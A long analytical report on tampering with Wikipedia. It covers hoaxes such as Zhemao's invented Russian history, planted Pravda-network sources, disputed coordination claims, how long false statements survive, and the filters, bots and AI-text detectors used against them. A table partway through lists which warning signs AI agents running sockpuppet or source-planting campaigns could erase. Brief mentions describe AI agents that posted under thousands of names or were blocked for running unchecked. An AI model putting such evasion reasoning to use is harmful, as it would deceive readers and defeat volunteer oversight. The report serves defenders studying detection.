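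The articles were consistent with one another, so a reader who doubted a battle could follow links to the general who had fought it and to the general's family, and find matching dates. The references looked scholarly and pointed to Russian books that few Chinese readers could check. Zhemao also claimed to have a degree in Russian history and a Russian husband, and other editors gave the account an award for its work. Volunteers translated at least one of the articles into English, Arabic and Russian, so a reader who compared language editions could also have found false agreement.

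Yifan, a Chinese novelist looking for material, uncovered the hoax in June 2022. The account of the silver mine was so detailed that Yifan looked for more about it outside Wikipedia. Russian speakers then checked the references and found that the cited pages or editions did not exist. In a published apology, Zhemao claimed to be a housewife with a high-school education who could read neither Russian nor English. Zhemao said the invention began as a way to fill gaps in machine translations, and that each falsehood then needed others to support it.

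Zhemao wrote all of the articles, so checking whether they agreed with each other would not have exposed the fabrication. A better test is to take five references from an author's articles on the most obscure subjects and ask someone who reads the language to find the exact pages. It also helps to check whether other sources mention the subject. A medieval mine with thousands of workers should appear in Russian histories of mining, so a long Chinese article about one that Russian historians have never mentioned is suspicious.

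### Planting sources for editors to cite

Zhemao's references failed as soon as someone looked for them. References planted through the source route pass that test.

The Pravda network is a group of websites that has published pro-Kremlin material since 2014, mostly copied from Telegram posts and Russian state media. In March 2025 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of a US think tank, and the Finnish firm CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the network's known addresses. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. The number of links had grown sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

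Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79 per cent of the total. English Wikipedia came next with 133, and French Wikipedia had 28. Most of the links pointed to an early site about Crimea, and many of the Russian pages containing them were biographies or articles on regional politics. A link on such a page may support only a harmless fact, such as the date of a local election.

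The count cannot show who added the links or whether they coordinated. DFRLab inferred coordination from biographies that overlapped in several languages, but Wikipedia's editors often translate biographies from one edition to another and keep the references, which would produce the same overlap. Bursts of new links in certain months could likewise reflect either a campaign or heavy news about the war. Wikipedia's version histories could help distinguish these explanations. If 40 accounts had each added a few links and done little else, that would be good evidence of a campaign. If hundreds of long-standing editors had each added one link, that would suggest the network was merely easy to find.

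Evidence from outside Wikipedia makes it quite plausible that volunteers linked to the network by mistake, since professional journalists and researchers did the same. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 other websites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Writers treated the network as a credible source on 81 per cent of these pages and explained that it belonged to a Russia-aligned operation on only 3 per cent. About 5 per cent of the sites had ties to the Russian state, while nearly 20 per cent belonged to news outlets, fact-checkers, universities and non-profit groups.

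False material can also reach Wikipedia indirectly through these websites. An editor who knows to avoid the Pravda network may cite a respectable magazine that relied on it, and the reference will look sound. Defenders should therefore trace an important claim back to the first place it appeared. Removing the links from Wikipedia is useful even when editors added them in good faith, partly because chatbots may draw on the same pages.

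### Disputed claims of coordination on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Editors can push articles in the same direction for years without anyone organising them, which makes accusations of coordination hard to settle. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Editing for Hate*, a report alleging that at least 30 editors had worked together to slant Wikipedia's articles against Israel. The ADL pointed to how much these editors wrote, and how often they worked on the same pages and communicated with one another, compared with other groups of editors.

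The Wikimedia Foundation replied that its preliminary review had found flawed conclusions unsupported by the ADL's data. It also complained that the ADL had not asked it for context. Editors who rejected the report argued that people with a strong interest in one subject will naturally often edit the same pages. ISD's experiment with pages about Ukraine partly supports this objection, because the groups it identified mostly corresponded to topics. Relations were already bad. In June 2024, English Wikipedia's editors had judged the ADL generally unreliable as a source on the conflict, which the ADL condemned.

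The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that rules on editors' conduct, barred eight editors from the topic in January 2025, two months before the ADL's report. Press reports described six of them as critical of Israel and two as supportive. The committee based its decisions on individual behaviour, such as non-neutral editing and repeatedly undoing other people's changes. It also created a sanction that limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits in the topic. The rulings support the complaint that some prolific editors broke the rules, but they do not show that 30 people acted as a group.

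Private messages have provided stronger evidence of coordination than editing statistics have. In 2008 the pro-Palestinian website Electronic Intifada published emails in which CAMERA, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group, organised volunteers to edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia administrators sanctioned several editors. In December 2024 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned at least one editor over canvassing connected with a chat server run by Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group.

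Both sides have since published more. ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) argues that bias persists and that nobody has reviewed the work of banned editors. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) reports the ADL's finding that 19 active accounts shape the framing of articles on Israel, Hamas and the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026) reports that, by the ADL's count, 91 per cent of one permanently banned editor's changes remained in place, though an edit can survive because it is accurate. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accuses the ADL and others of watching editors to expose and intimidate them, and of pressuring the Foundation. The ADL and Tech for Palestine are both parties to the dispute, so a defender who receives a complaint from either should ask for the particular edits, check them against their sources, and require separate evidence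 for any claim of coordination.

### Warning signs and what AI agents could hide

The table lists signs that exposed past campaigns, or could have exposed them earlier. The judgements about AI agents are inferences from these cases. An agent can remove signs that come from human habit or fatigue, such as repeated wording, much more easily than signs that depend on other people's records or on who benefits.

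| Method | Warning sign | Could an AI agent remove it? | What a defender can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid sockpuppets | Accounts share wording, edit summaries or a routine, as in the Orangemoody and Woodard cases | Largely, by giving each account its own habits, although agents built on one model may still write alike | Whether the accounts keep helping the same client |
| Paid sockpuppets | Accounts share an internet address or device | Yes, by using different connections, as the Woodard network did without agents | Timing, and the subjects the accounts have in common |
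| Paid sockpuppets | Small changes always favour one person, company or government | No, because the client is paying for that result | The combined effect of all changes to a page over several years |
| Captured administrators | Blocks fall mostly on critics | No, because silencing critics is how the group keeps control | The public log of blocks, read by people from another edition |
| Captured administrators | The same few accounts decide every election | Partly, by supplying many voters with believable histories | Who gains power, and whether known people will vouch for the voters |
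| Captured administrators | Former editors complain elsewhere for years | No, though agents could bury the complaints under false ones | The edits and blocks that each complaint cites |
| Invented world | One author writes most of the articles that support one another | Yes, by spreading them over many accounts | Whether anything outside the reference work confirms them |
| Invented world | Cited books or pages do not exist | Yes, by citing real books that do not support the text | The cited page, read by someone who knows the language |
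| Planted sources | Many references lead to one little-known group of sites | Partly, by creating new sites with different names and styles | Who owns the sites, and where each claim first appeared |
| Planted sources | Several articles repeat the same passage | Yes, by rewriting it for each site | Whether any of the articles has independent evidence |
| Planted sources | New accounts add the links and do little else | Largely, by making other useful edits first | Which accounts added the links, across all language editions |

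## Estimating how long a false statement survives

Survival time is how long a false entry stays in place before someone flags or removes it. Patrollers catch many false articles within minutes, but Zhemao's invented silver mine stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for years before a reader doubted it. Survival time and the rate at which new ones arrive determine how many false entries readers can come across on a given day. If an attacker adds ten false statements a day and each lasts five days on average, about 50 are in place at any time. At the same rate, an average survival time of 100 days leaves about 1,000 in place.

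### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Studies of Wikipedia's reliability have usually counted errors at a single moment. In 2005 *Nature* compared science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. In *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), the philosopher Magnus calculated from the raw data that Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article and Britannica 3.0, and that Wikipedia's articles varied more. Magnus objected that such counts treat a changing work as fixed. A reader may open an article just after someone has falsified or repaired it.

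An average can also hide a large attack. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of facts on English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, summarised the paper and put the number of such facts at 80 million or more. An attacker who planted 10,000 false statements would raise that number by about one part in 8,000. A survey of overall accuracy would almost certainly miss the change, even if every planted statement was a drug dose.

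### Hoax articles on English Wikipedia

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. Most were about people, things or events that did not exist. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived from patrol, the check that experienced volunteers make of each new article, until someone flagged it. Volunteers patrolled 80 per cent of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95 per cent within a day.

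Editors flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92 per cent within a day and 96 per cent within a month. About 1 per cent lasted more than a year. Detection slowed sharply after the first hour, probably because editors deliberately check articles only during patrol. The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to survive further. One that survived its first day had a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of lasting another year.

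Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Half had three or fewer views a day, while 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each.

The researchers examined 301 "successful" hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. Their median length was 134 words, against 71 for genuine articles created on the same days. Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subject in other articles first. Among articles whose subjects were already mentioned elsewhere, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article for 24 per cent of successful hoaxes, but for under 5 per cent of genuine articles. Editors who had not logged in wrote 45 per cent of these first mentions of hoaxes, and the researchers suspected that many of those editors were the hoaxers.

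Kumar and colleagues tested how well ordinary readers can spot a hoax by matching 64 successful hoaxes with 64 genuine articles of similar appearance, making 320 pairs. Ten paid online workers judged each pair without searching the web or following links. The workers picked the hoax 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoaxes were generally longer. They knew that one article in each pair was false, so a reader without that warning would probably do worse.

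A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items, scored 86 per cent on the same pairs. It had information the workers lacked, including the creator's editing history and the links among related articles. When the researchers limited it to the articles' appearance, it scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing. Reviewers would therefore probably gain more from checking who wrote an article and what else mentions its subject than from reading the text more closely.

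### What happens to 10,000 planted articles

Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 false articles and they survive at the rates in the hoax study.

| Time since patrol | False articles still in place |
|---|---|
| One hour | 1,000 |
| One day | 800 |
| One month | 400 |
| One year | 100 |

The last figure is rough. If each of the 800 articles that outlast the first day has an 18 per cent chance of lasting another year, about 144 will do so. The study's "one in a hundred" is rounded.

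The few false articles that survive longest account for nearly all the harm. The 9,000 articles caught within an hour are on display for a total of at most 375 days, compared with at least 36,500 days for the 100 that last more than a year. The median survival time is under an hour, but the mean is at least four and a half days, so a defender who looks only at the median will badly underestimate how much false material readers see.

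An attacker using AI agents could submit 10,000 articles and might accept losing 9,600 of them if the other 400 lasted a month. But that many new articles in a short time would alert patrollers, so fewer than 400 would survive.

### Experiments with small false facts

The hoax study does not cover a wrong number in a genuine article, because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as a hoax. A few people have therefore planted false facts to see what happened to them.

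Two early trials on Wikipedia gave opposite results. In 2004 professor Alexander Halavais used one account to add 13 false claims, including that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). Also in 2004, Frozen North reported in *Wikipedia != Authoritative?* that all five errors Frozen North had planted over five days lasted until Frozen North removed them.

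The difference probably comes from how each person spread the errors out. Magnus explains that an editor noticed bad changes from Halavais's account and then undid everything else it had added, which Magnus calls an "association effect". The 13 removals therefore amount to about one detection, and they are weak evidence of how long a single false statement would survive if its account had made no other bad edits.

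*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) describes an experiment on articles about philosophers in which Magnus tried to avoid this effect. The raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 invented statements, such as one that Karl Popper had lived on a cooperative farm and praised milking cows as a preparation for philosophy. Within 48 hours editors removed 15, flagged three as doubtful and left 18 untouched. Editors still found some of the statements by following one account's edits. After adjusting for this and other factors, Magnus counted 10 of 28 as corrected or flagged, or 36 per cent. The usual summary, that editors fixed a third to a half, covers both the raw and adjusted figures.

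With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 54 per cent. Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* gives the median response time as two hours and 15 minutes, but this covers only the statements editors dealt with. Magnus's policy was to remove the rest after 48 hours, so the experiment cannot show how long they would have lasted. However, one claim, that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol, was still in place after almost 52 hours, when an editor repairing unrelated vandalism marked it as needing a citation.

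*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the experiment and found "surprisingly similar results". This suggests that Wikipedia became little better at detecting isolated, plausible falsehoods over those 15 years, although the first sample was too small to rule out a substantial improvement.

Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, left errors in place for much longer. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes his account, in which he inserted false information into 30 articles and it lasted for weeks or months in 63 per cent of them (19 articles). According to a Washington Post report reprinted by IOL, a South African news site, there were 31 articles, and half the errors were still undiscovered after more than two months. One error blamed inflammation pain on the body's release of rhyolite,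 a volcanic rock. Kohs chose the articles and wanted to make a point, so the result is a poor estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

Even so, Kohs's figure fits Magnus's quite well. About 64 per cent of Magnus's isolated statements survived for two days, and 63 per cent of Kohs's survived for weeks. A false fact that survives the first two days may therefore have a good chance of lasting much longer. Only 8 per cent of the hoax articles survived one day.

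### Which way the hoax figures err

The share of hoaxes lasting more than a year is the least certain figure in the study. The data include only hoaxes that somebody caught, so they understate how long hoaxes survive. Of the 21,218 hoaxes in the data, 1 per cent, or about 212, lasted more than a year. If another 212 hoaxes more than a year old were still undiscovered, that share would double to about 2 per cent, while the share flagged within an hour would fall only from 90 to 89 per cent.

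Undiscovered hoaxes certainly existed. Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier over Wikipedia's history and found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had stood for six years and 11 months. infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, "How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?"* (2014) recounts another falsehood that stood for over five years until EJ Dickson, a journalist who had helped write it, confessed. An article on Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal god, lasted nearly ten years. According to IOL, one editor corrected its grammar in 2006 and another noted its lack of sources three years later, but nobody tagged it as a possible hoax until November 2014. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* describes a hoax found later that had lasted ten years and one month.

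Measuring survival from the time an article is patrolled also shortens the figures, because readers can see the article before anyone has checked it. The wait is usually less than an hour, but IOL reports that 5,476 pages were awaiting review in 2015, the oldest for 111 days. In addition, many of the hoaxes were pranks with titles like "Burger King Stunners". Someone falsifying medical information would write more carefully, so the rates for all hoaxes probably understate how long tampering lasts.

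The study's focus on whole articles also tends to make its estimate too low. Volunteers patrol new articles but may never check an edit to an old one, so an altered fact will usually last longer than a hoax article, except perhaps on a closely watched page.

Capable language models have made both attack and defence easier since 2016. A model can write long, well-formatted articles with references, the kind that the paid workers tended to believe. The Signpost's *An article is a construct* (2013) argued that editors remove unreferenced falsehoods quickly but rarely check those with plausible references. For defenders, The Signpost reports that experienced editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies in the same time when they used CLAIRE, the AI tool behind the 3.3 per cent estimate. But CLAIRE looks for contradictions, so it helps only if the correct fact appears elsewhere. The 2016 figures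 probably underestimate how long false statements from a careful attacker with a model would survive, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

A maintainer can also overestimate how long false statements survive. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) used a public list of 190 known hoaxes. The list includes only hoaxes that went undetected for more than a month or that reliable media covered, so survival times calculated from it would be far too long.

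### The ethics of planting errors

Anyone who plants errors in a public work deceives readers who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people had seen the false claim about volcanic rock. Magnus's 48-hour limit reduced the harm, but someone could still act on a false drug dose in that time.

False statements also spread beyond the experimenter's reach. In August 2008 an anonymous user edited Wikipedia to name Joe Streater as a culprit in a 1970s basketball scandal, although Streater had not played that season. Kolbe reports in *How Spurious Wikipedia Edits Can Attach a Name To a Scandal* that the name stayed up for more than six years and that newspapers and television repeated it. Although this edit was not part of a research experiment, an error planted for one can spread in the same way, and deleting it from Wikipedia does not remove the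 copies.

An administrator blocked Kohs's account after Kohs had corrected only eight of the 30 articles. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, believing that editors must undo a blocked user's changes on sight. An experimenter should therefore give a trusted administrator the complete list of falsehoods before starting.

Covert experiments use up volunteers' goodwill even when the text is accurate. A volunteer complains on their blog, chem.vander-lingen.nl, about an account that posted chemistry articles for an experiment, apparently the one by Thompson and Hanley. Volunteers had helped to fix the articles, believing they came from a school or university project. The early experiments provided evidence about small facts that the hoax study could not, but repeating them is harder to justify now that maintainers can learn much of this without misleading anyone.

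### Measuring detection without harming readers

A version history already contains thousands of dated errors. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia's to follow 1,181 citations of retracted papers. In 71.6 per cent of cases, the Wikipedia article had cited the paper before its retraction or had cited it later without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years, measured from when the paper was both retracted and cited until an editor removed the citation or added a warning to the text. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives a much shorter median, 228 days, for the physical sciences.

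A warning in the reference list alone did not count as a correction, which lengthens these times. A sentence can also be true even if the paper it cites is unsound. Still, the result is a useful guide to the source route, because these papers stayed in articles for years after being publicly declared unreliable. A sham paper that no journal has withdrawn would probably last longer.

Shi and colleagues' calculation included the citations that were still uncorrected when the study ended. To see why this matters, suppose a maintainer follows 100 false statements, and editors remove 40 in the first week. Another 20 are still in place but only a week old, so nobody knows how long they will last. Editors remove ten of the other 40 by the end of the month.

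A false statement's chance of lasting a week is 60 out of 100, and its chance of then lasting the month is 30 out of 40. Multiplying the two gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a 45 per cent chance of lasting the month. If the maintainer counted only the 50 statements that editors caught, it would seem that 80 per cent disappear within a week and none outlast the month.

The maintainer can use retractions as a ready-made list of errors. For other subjects, specialists can check a random sample of statements against independent sources and then look up when each false one was added. This finds errors that nobody had noticed, but it over-represents long-lived ones, because a false statement that lasts a year is 365 times as likely to be present on the day of the audit as one that lasts a day.

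Where reviewers approve changes before publication, a maintainer can add false test edits to the review queue and count how many the reviewers accept. The software must discard every test edit after the decision so that none reaches readers. On Wikipedia, anyone can see pending edits in a page's version history, so the test would need a private copy of the queue. Database maintainers could run the same test with false deposits on a test server. This method doesn't work for the many English Wikipedia pages where edits go live at once, so maintainers have to rely on histories and audits for those pages.

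Reviewers should agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will come, and the maintainer should publish only the overall result, because volunteers who feel watched may leave. The test edits should copy likely attacks, such as a changed dose or a citation to a real source that does not support the sentence, and should not be about living people. If reviewers catch about 60 per cent, 30 tests give a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points and 200 tests give about 7. At three minutes each, 200 tests take ten hours of reviewers' time.

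The maintainer can combine this result with the survival times from the version history. If reviewers accept 80 of 200 test edits, and half the false statements that pass review last a month, about 20 per cent of planted statements would pass review and last a month. The true figure may be higher, since reviewers who know about the tests will probably read more carefully than usual. Spreading the tests over several months should reduce that effect.

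## Screening edits to an encyclopedia

An edit to Wikipedia passes through several layers of screening, only some of which involve a person. Limits on new accounts and automatic filters apply before the software saves the edit. Scoring programs rate it within seconds. On some pages a reviewer must then approve it, while on others a volunteer might not read it. Investigators who look for connected accounts usually get involved last. Volunteers built most of these layers to stop vandalism, and the layers do stop a lot of it. But an edit that changes a drug's daily limit from 40 milligrams to 400 and leaves the citation in place looks like routine maintenance at almost every stage.

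### Account limits and edit filters

The software that runs Wikipedia limits how many edits a new account can save in a minute and how many accounts one internet address can open in a day, regardless of what the edits contain. Most newcomers never notice these caps, though a class of students sharing one connection can reach the limit on new accounts. The caps work against a single account making hundreds of edits an hour, but a cap on each account would hardly have slowed the agents on DseWiki, which posted under thousands of names.

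Edit filters check each change against rules written by volunteers. A rule can combine facts about the account and the edit, for example that the account is new and the edit deletes most of the page. A match can trigger a warning, flag the edit for patrollers or block it. Each rule has its own error rate, so no single figure describes how well filters work. Filters are good at catching things volunteers have seen before, such as a particular insult or a link to a known spam site. A rule that stopped new accounts from changing any number would catch the false drug dose, but it would also stop newcomers from updating populations and football scores.

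Lists of suspect websites can help editors detect tampering through cited sources. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. That count does not show that the statements citing these sites are false or that anyone planted them. In *IA et faux médias*, Truong (2026) announced that Next and the charity Wikimédia France were working together on a moderation tool aimed at such sites. But a list misses any site that an attacker has only recently set up.

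### Automated scoring

ClueBot NG, a bot run by volunteers, undoes suspected vandalism on English Wikipedia, usually within seconds. Its makers trained it on edits that people had labeled as vandalism or constructive. One part calculates how strongly each added word or pair of words points to vandalism. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. The operators choose a false-positive rate (the share of constructive edits that the bot may wrongly flag) and use it to calculate the score above which the bot should act.

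According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot caught about 55 per cent of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.25 per cent. The operators later lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, which reduced the share it caught to about 40 per cent. People make about 4.5 million edits a month on English Wikipedia, so even the lower rate could mean several thousand wrongly undone edits each month.

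Some exemptions lower that number. The bot ignores any account on its list of trusted users, and any account with enough edits and few enough warnings. It also normally undoes a user's edits to the same page only once a day. These exemptions spare honest editors, but they also let an attacker who has built up a respectable account get past the bot, whatever the edit contains. A newer account could probably also get the false dose through, since replacing 40 with 400 adds no word that is common in vandalism.

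The Wikimedia Foundation's newer "revert-risk" models estimate the probability that other editors will undo an edit. One use is to highlight risky edits in the list of recent changes, where a person decides what to do. Here the Foundation aims for a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The tracker's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* reports how the model would have performed at that setting on edits from August 2024 to September 2025. On German Wikipedia, it would have flagged 108,265 of the 135,169 edits that editors undid, but also 486,875 edits that they kept. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts for five language editions.

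| Edition | Edits that editors undid | Undone edits that the model flagged | Flagged edits that editors undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Lithuanian | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| Malay | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

A maintainer therefore can't assume that a model that works well in Lithuanian will work in Malay. The counts also treat any edit that nobody undid as good, which is a weakness when screening for tampering. If editors missed a false dose and the model flagged it, the test would record the flag as a mistake. A model trained on such data may learn to pass the edits that people fail to notice.

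Automoderator, another of the Foundation's tools, undoes high-scoring edits without human review, so it needs a much stricter threshold. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* describes a trial calculation on 4,508 edits made to Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in plain language, in the last week of January 2026. Staff used a threshold they expected to produce an error rate of about 1 per cent. At that threshold, Automoderator would have undone about 83 edits a day, while people and bots together actually undid about 73. A staff member concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that edition. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation advises communities adopting the multilingual model to start with a threshold such as 0.99 and lower it gradually while watching for mistakes.

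The same analysis estimated the existing bot's mistakes by counting the reverts that someone other than the original editor later undid. The result was 6.2 per cent, which is probably only two mistakes, because the published percentages imply that the bot made about 32 reverts that week. On Romanian Wikipedia the figure was 1.7 per cent. Both figures are shares of the bots' reverts, whereas ClueBot NG's 0.1 per cent is a share of all honest edits, so they are not comparable. They are also likely to be too low, because a newcomer whose honest edit is reverted may leave, and then nobody restores it. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a vandalism detector for Wikidata, cites earlier research showing that reverts can deter newcomers from contributing.

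### Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

Suppose an encyclopedia receives 100,000 edits, of which 100 are tampering. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest edits will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be real.

In general, if a share *p* of edits are tampered, and the detector has a catch rate *c* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

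*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The German and Urdu figures show the same effect in real data. In both editions, the model flagged 80 per cent of the edits that editors undid and wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the rest. But editors undid only about one edit in 500 on Urdu Wikipedia, compared with one in 25 on German Wikipedia. As a result, only 1 per cent of the Urdu flags were correct, compared with 18 per cent of the German ones.

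A detector whose alarms are 92 per cent false can still save reviewers a lot of work. At three minutes each, reading all 100,000 edits would take 5,000 hours, while reading the 1,089 flagged ones would take about 54. But a bot that undid every flagged edit would remove 11 honest edits for each tampered one, so people should review flagged edits before undoing them.

Reducing the false-positive rate helps more than raising the catch rate. If the detector caught all 100 tampered edits, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. If it still caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest edits, the share would rise to 47 per cent. That second improvement is hard to achieve, because when ClueBot NG's operators reduced its false-positive rate from 0.25 to 0.1 per cent, they had to accept that it would catch over a quarter fewer bad edits.

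### Reviewers, patrollers and investigators

German Wikipedia holds newcomers' edits for approval under a system called flagged revisions. This keeps most readers from seeing a false drug dose while it is in the queue, but it also delays honest newcomers' corrections. Reviewers mainly look for obvious damage, as they do on the English edition's protected pages. The German revert counts can't show how well this works against tampering, because they don't separate edits reverted after a reviewer accepted them from edits a reviewer rejected at once.

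Where edits go live at once, human patrol is the main check, and it catches hoax articles far more reliably than isolated false facts. Patrollers also have a large backlog. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles contained at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. The paper presents a model that finds sentences in need of a reference and evaluates it on the ten editions with the most active users. The model helps find unsourced claims, whether true or false, but it will not flag a false sentence that has a citation.

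Investigators who link accounts by similar edits or shared internet addresses usually detect them late, as in the Orangemoody case. Their work can also hurt honest editors, because people who share an interest or a university network can look connected. Investigators have little to compare when each account makes only one false edit.

### The English Wikipedia rule against AI-written text

English Wikipedia's rule of 20 March 2026 applied to all AI-written article text, extending an earlier guideline that had covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it, according to Adair.

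The rule lets editors use AI to polish their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions. According to heise online, translators must know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is right, and must check the original article's sources. The translation exception could be a weak point, since 404 Media found AI-translated articles with swapped sources, unexplained sentences without references, and paragraphs based on unrelated material.

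The main argument for the rule is that it saves volunteers' time. 404 Media quotes an explanation that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a person can. Volunteers had blocked one such agent, TomWikiAssist, earlier that month. Another editor, David Lovett, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it not strict enough.

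German Wikipedia adopted its own ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in support. It still allows editors to use AI for translation, research and help with finding errors.

Enforcing these rules is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. According to heise online, the English guidance tells editors not to reject text for its style alone, but to consider whether it meets the content policies and look at the author's recent edits. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written themselves, and that their formal complaints achieved nothing. This is only one side of the dispute, but it shows how a project can lose an experienced contributor over an accusation.

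English Wikipedia has had a faster procedure for the clearest cases since August 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that an administrator can delete an AI-generated article that meets set criteria without the week of discussion normally needed. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the volunteers who clean up AI text, explains that a high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion.

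Nobody knows exactly how much AI-generated text Wikipedia contains. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two detectors to set a lower bound. They estimated that 4.36 per cent of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content, as The Signpost reported. They had set the detectors to flag at most 1 per cent of articles written before language models were widely available, so up to 29 of the roughly 127 flagged articles could be false alarms. The estimate is also more than two years old.

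Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) gives more recent figures for newcomers on the organisation's courses. The share of their work flagged by the AI detector Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10 per cent. This figure is a poor guide to new articles in general, because the students had received training and warnings about AI and much of the flagged work was in practice drafts.

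### How well detectors recognise AI text

Developers often test AI-text detectors on whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line request. Wikipedia editors are more likely to ask a model to continue a paragraph, summarise an article or make a sentence more neutral. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on these tasks. They collected human-written passages in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese and had six language models produce 152,910 matching texts. They gave the models the kind of material an editor would supply, such as source passages or the rest of the article.

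Four ready-made detectors were more than 93 per cent accurate on English articles written from simple requests, but only 47 to 73 per cent accurate on the editing tasks, where guessing would give 50. Detectors trained on the particular task averaged about 80 to 92 per cent on paragraphs and summaries, but only 65 per cent on single sentences that a model had made more neutral.

Part of the explanation is that a model given good material and narrow instructions writes more like a person. The ready-made tests also let detectors rely on superficial clues. A detector that Quaremba and colleagues trained on articles generated from simple requests depended heavily on formatting marks, such as the equals signs around Wikipedia's headings, and never scored above 73.3 per cent on the realistic English tasks. Training on one editing task also did not prepare a detector well for the others, so the researchers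 recommend training on a mixture of tasks.

Half the texts in these tests were machine-written, which makes the scores look better than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of human text and 90 per cent of AI text, and 5 per cent of edits contain AI text. Out of 1,000 edits, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. The study's language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones, whose text may be harder to recognise.

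Pangram, which the study did not test, seems to raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia prose. Wiki Education ran years of old student work through it, and it flagged no text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). It was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines. Pangram's maker gives Wiki Education free access, but Princeton researchers working with Wiki Education's technology chief got the same result on student edits from 2015 onwards. Nobody knows how much AI text Pangram misses. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure this, and tools that disguise AI writing are improving.

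### AI-written text and false text

An AI-text detector's score doesn't directly measure whether a statement is true. The detector could pass a false dose typed by a person and flag a correct one written by a model. Even a perfect detector would have nothing to flag if an edit only changed a dose from 40 to 400.

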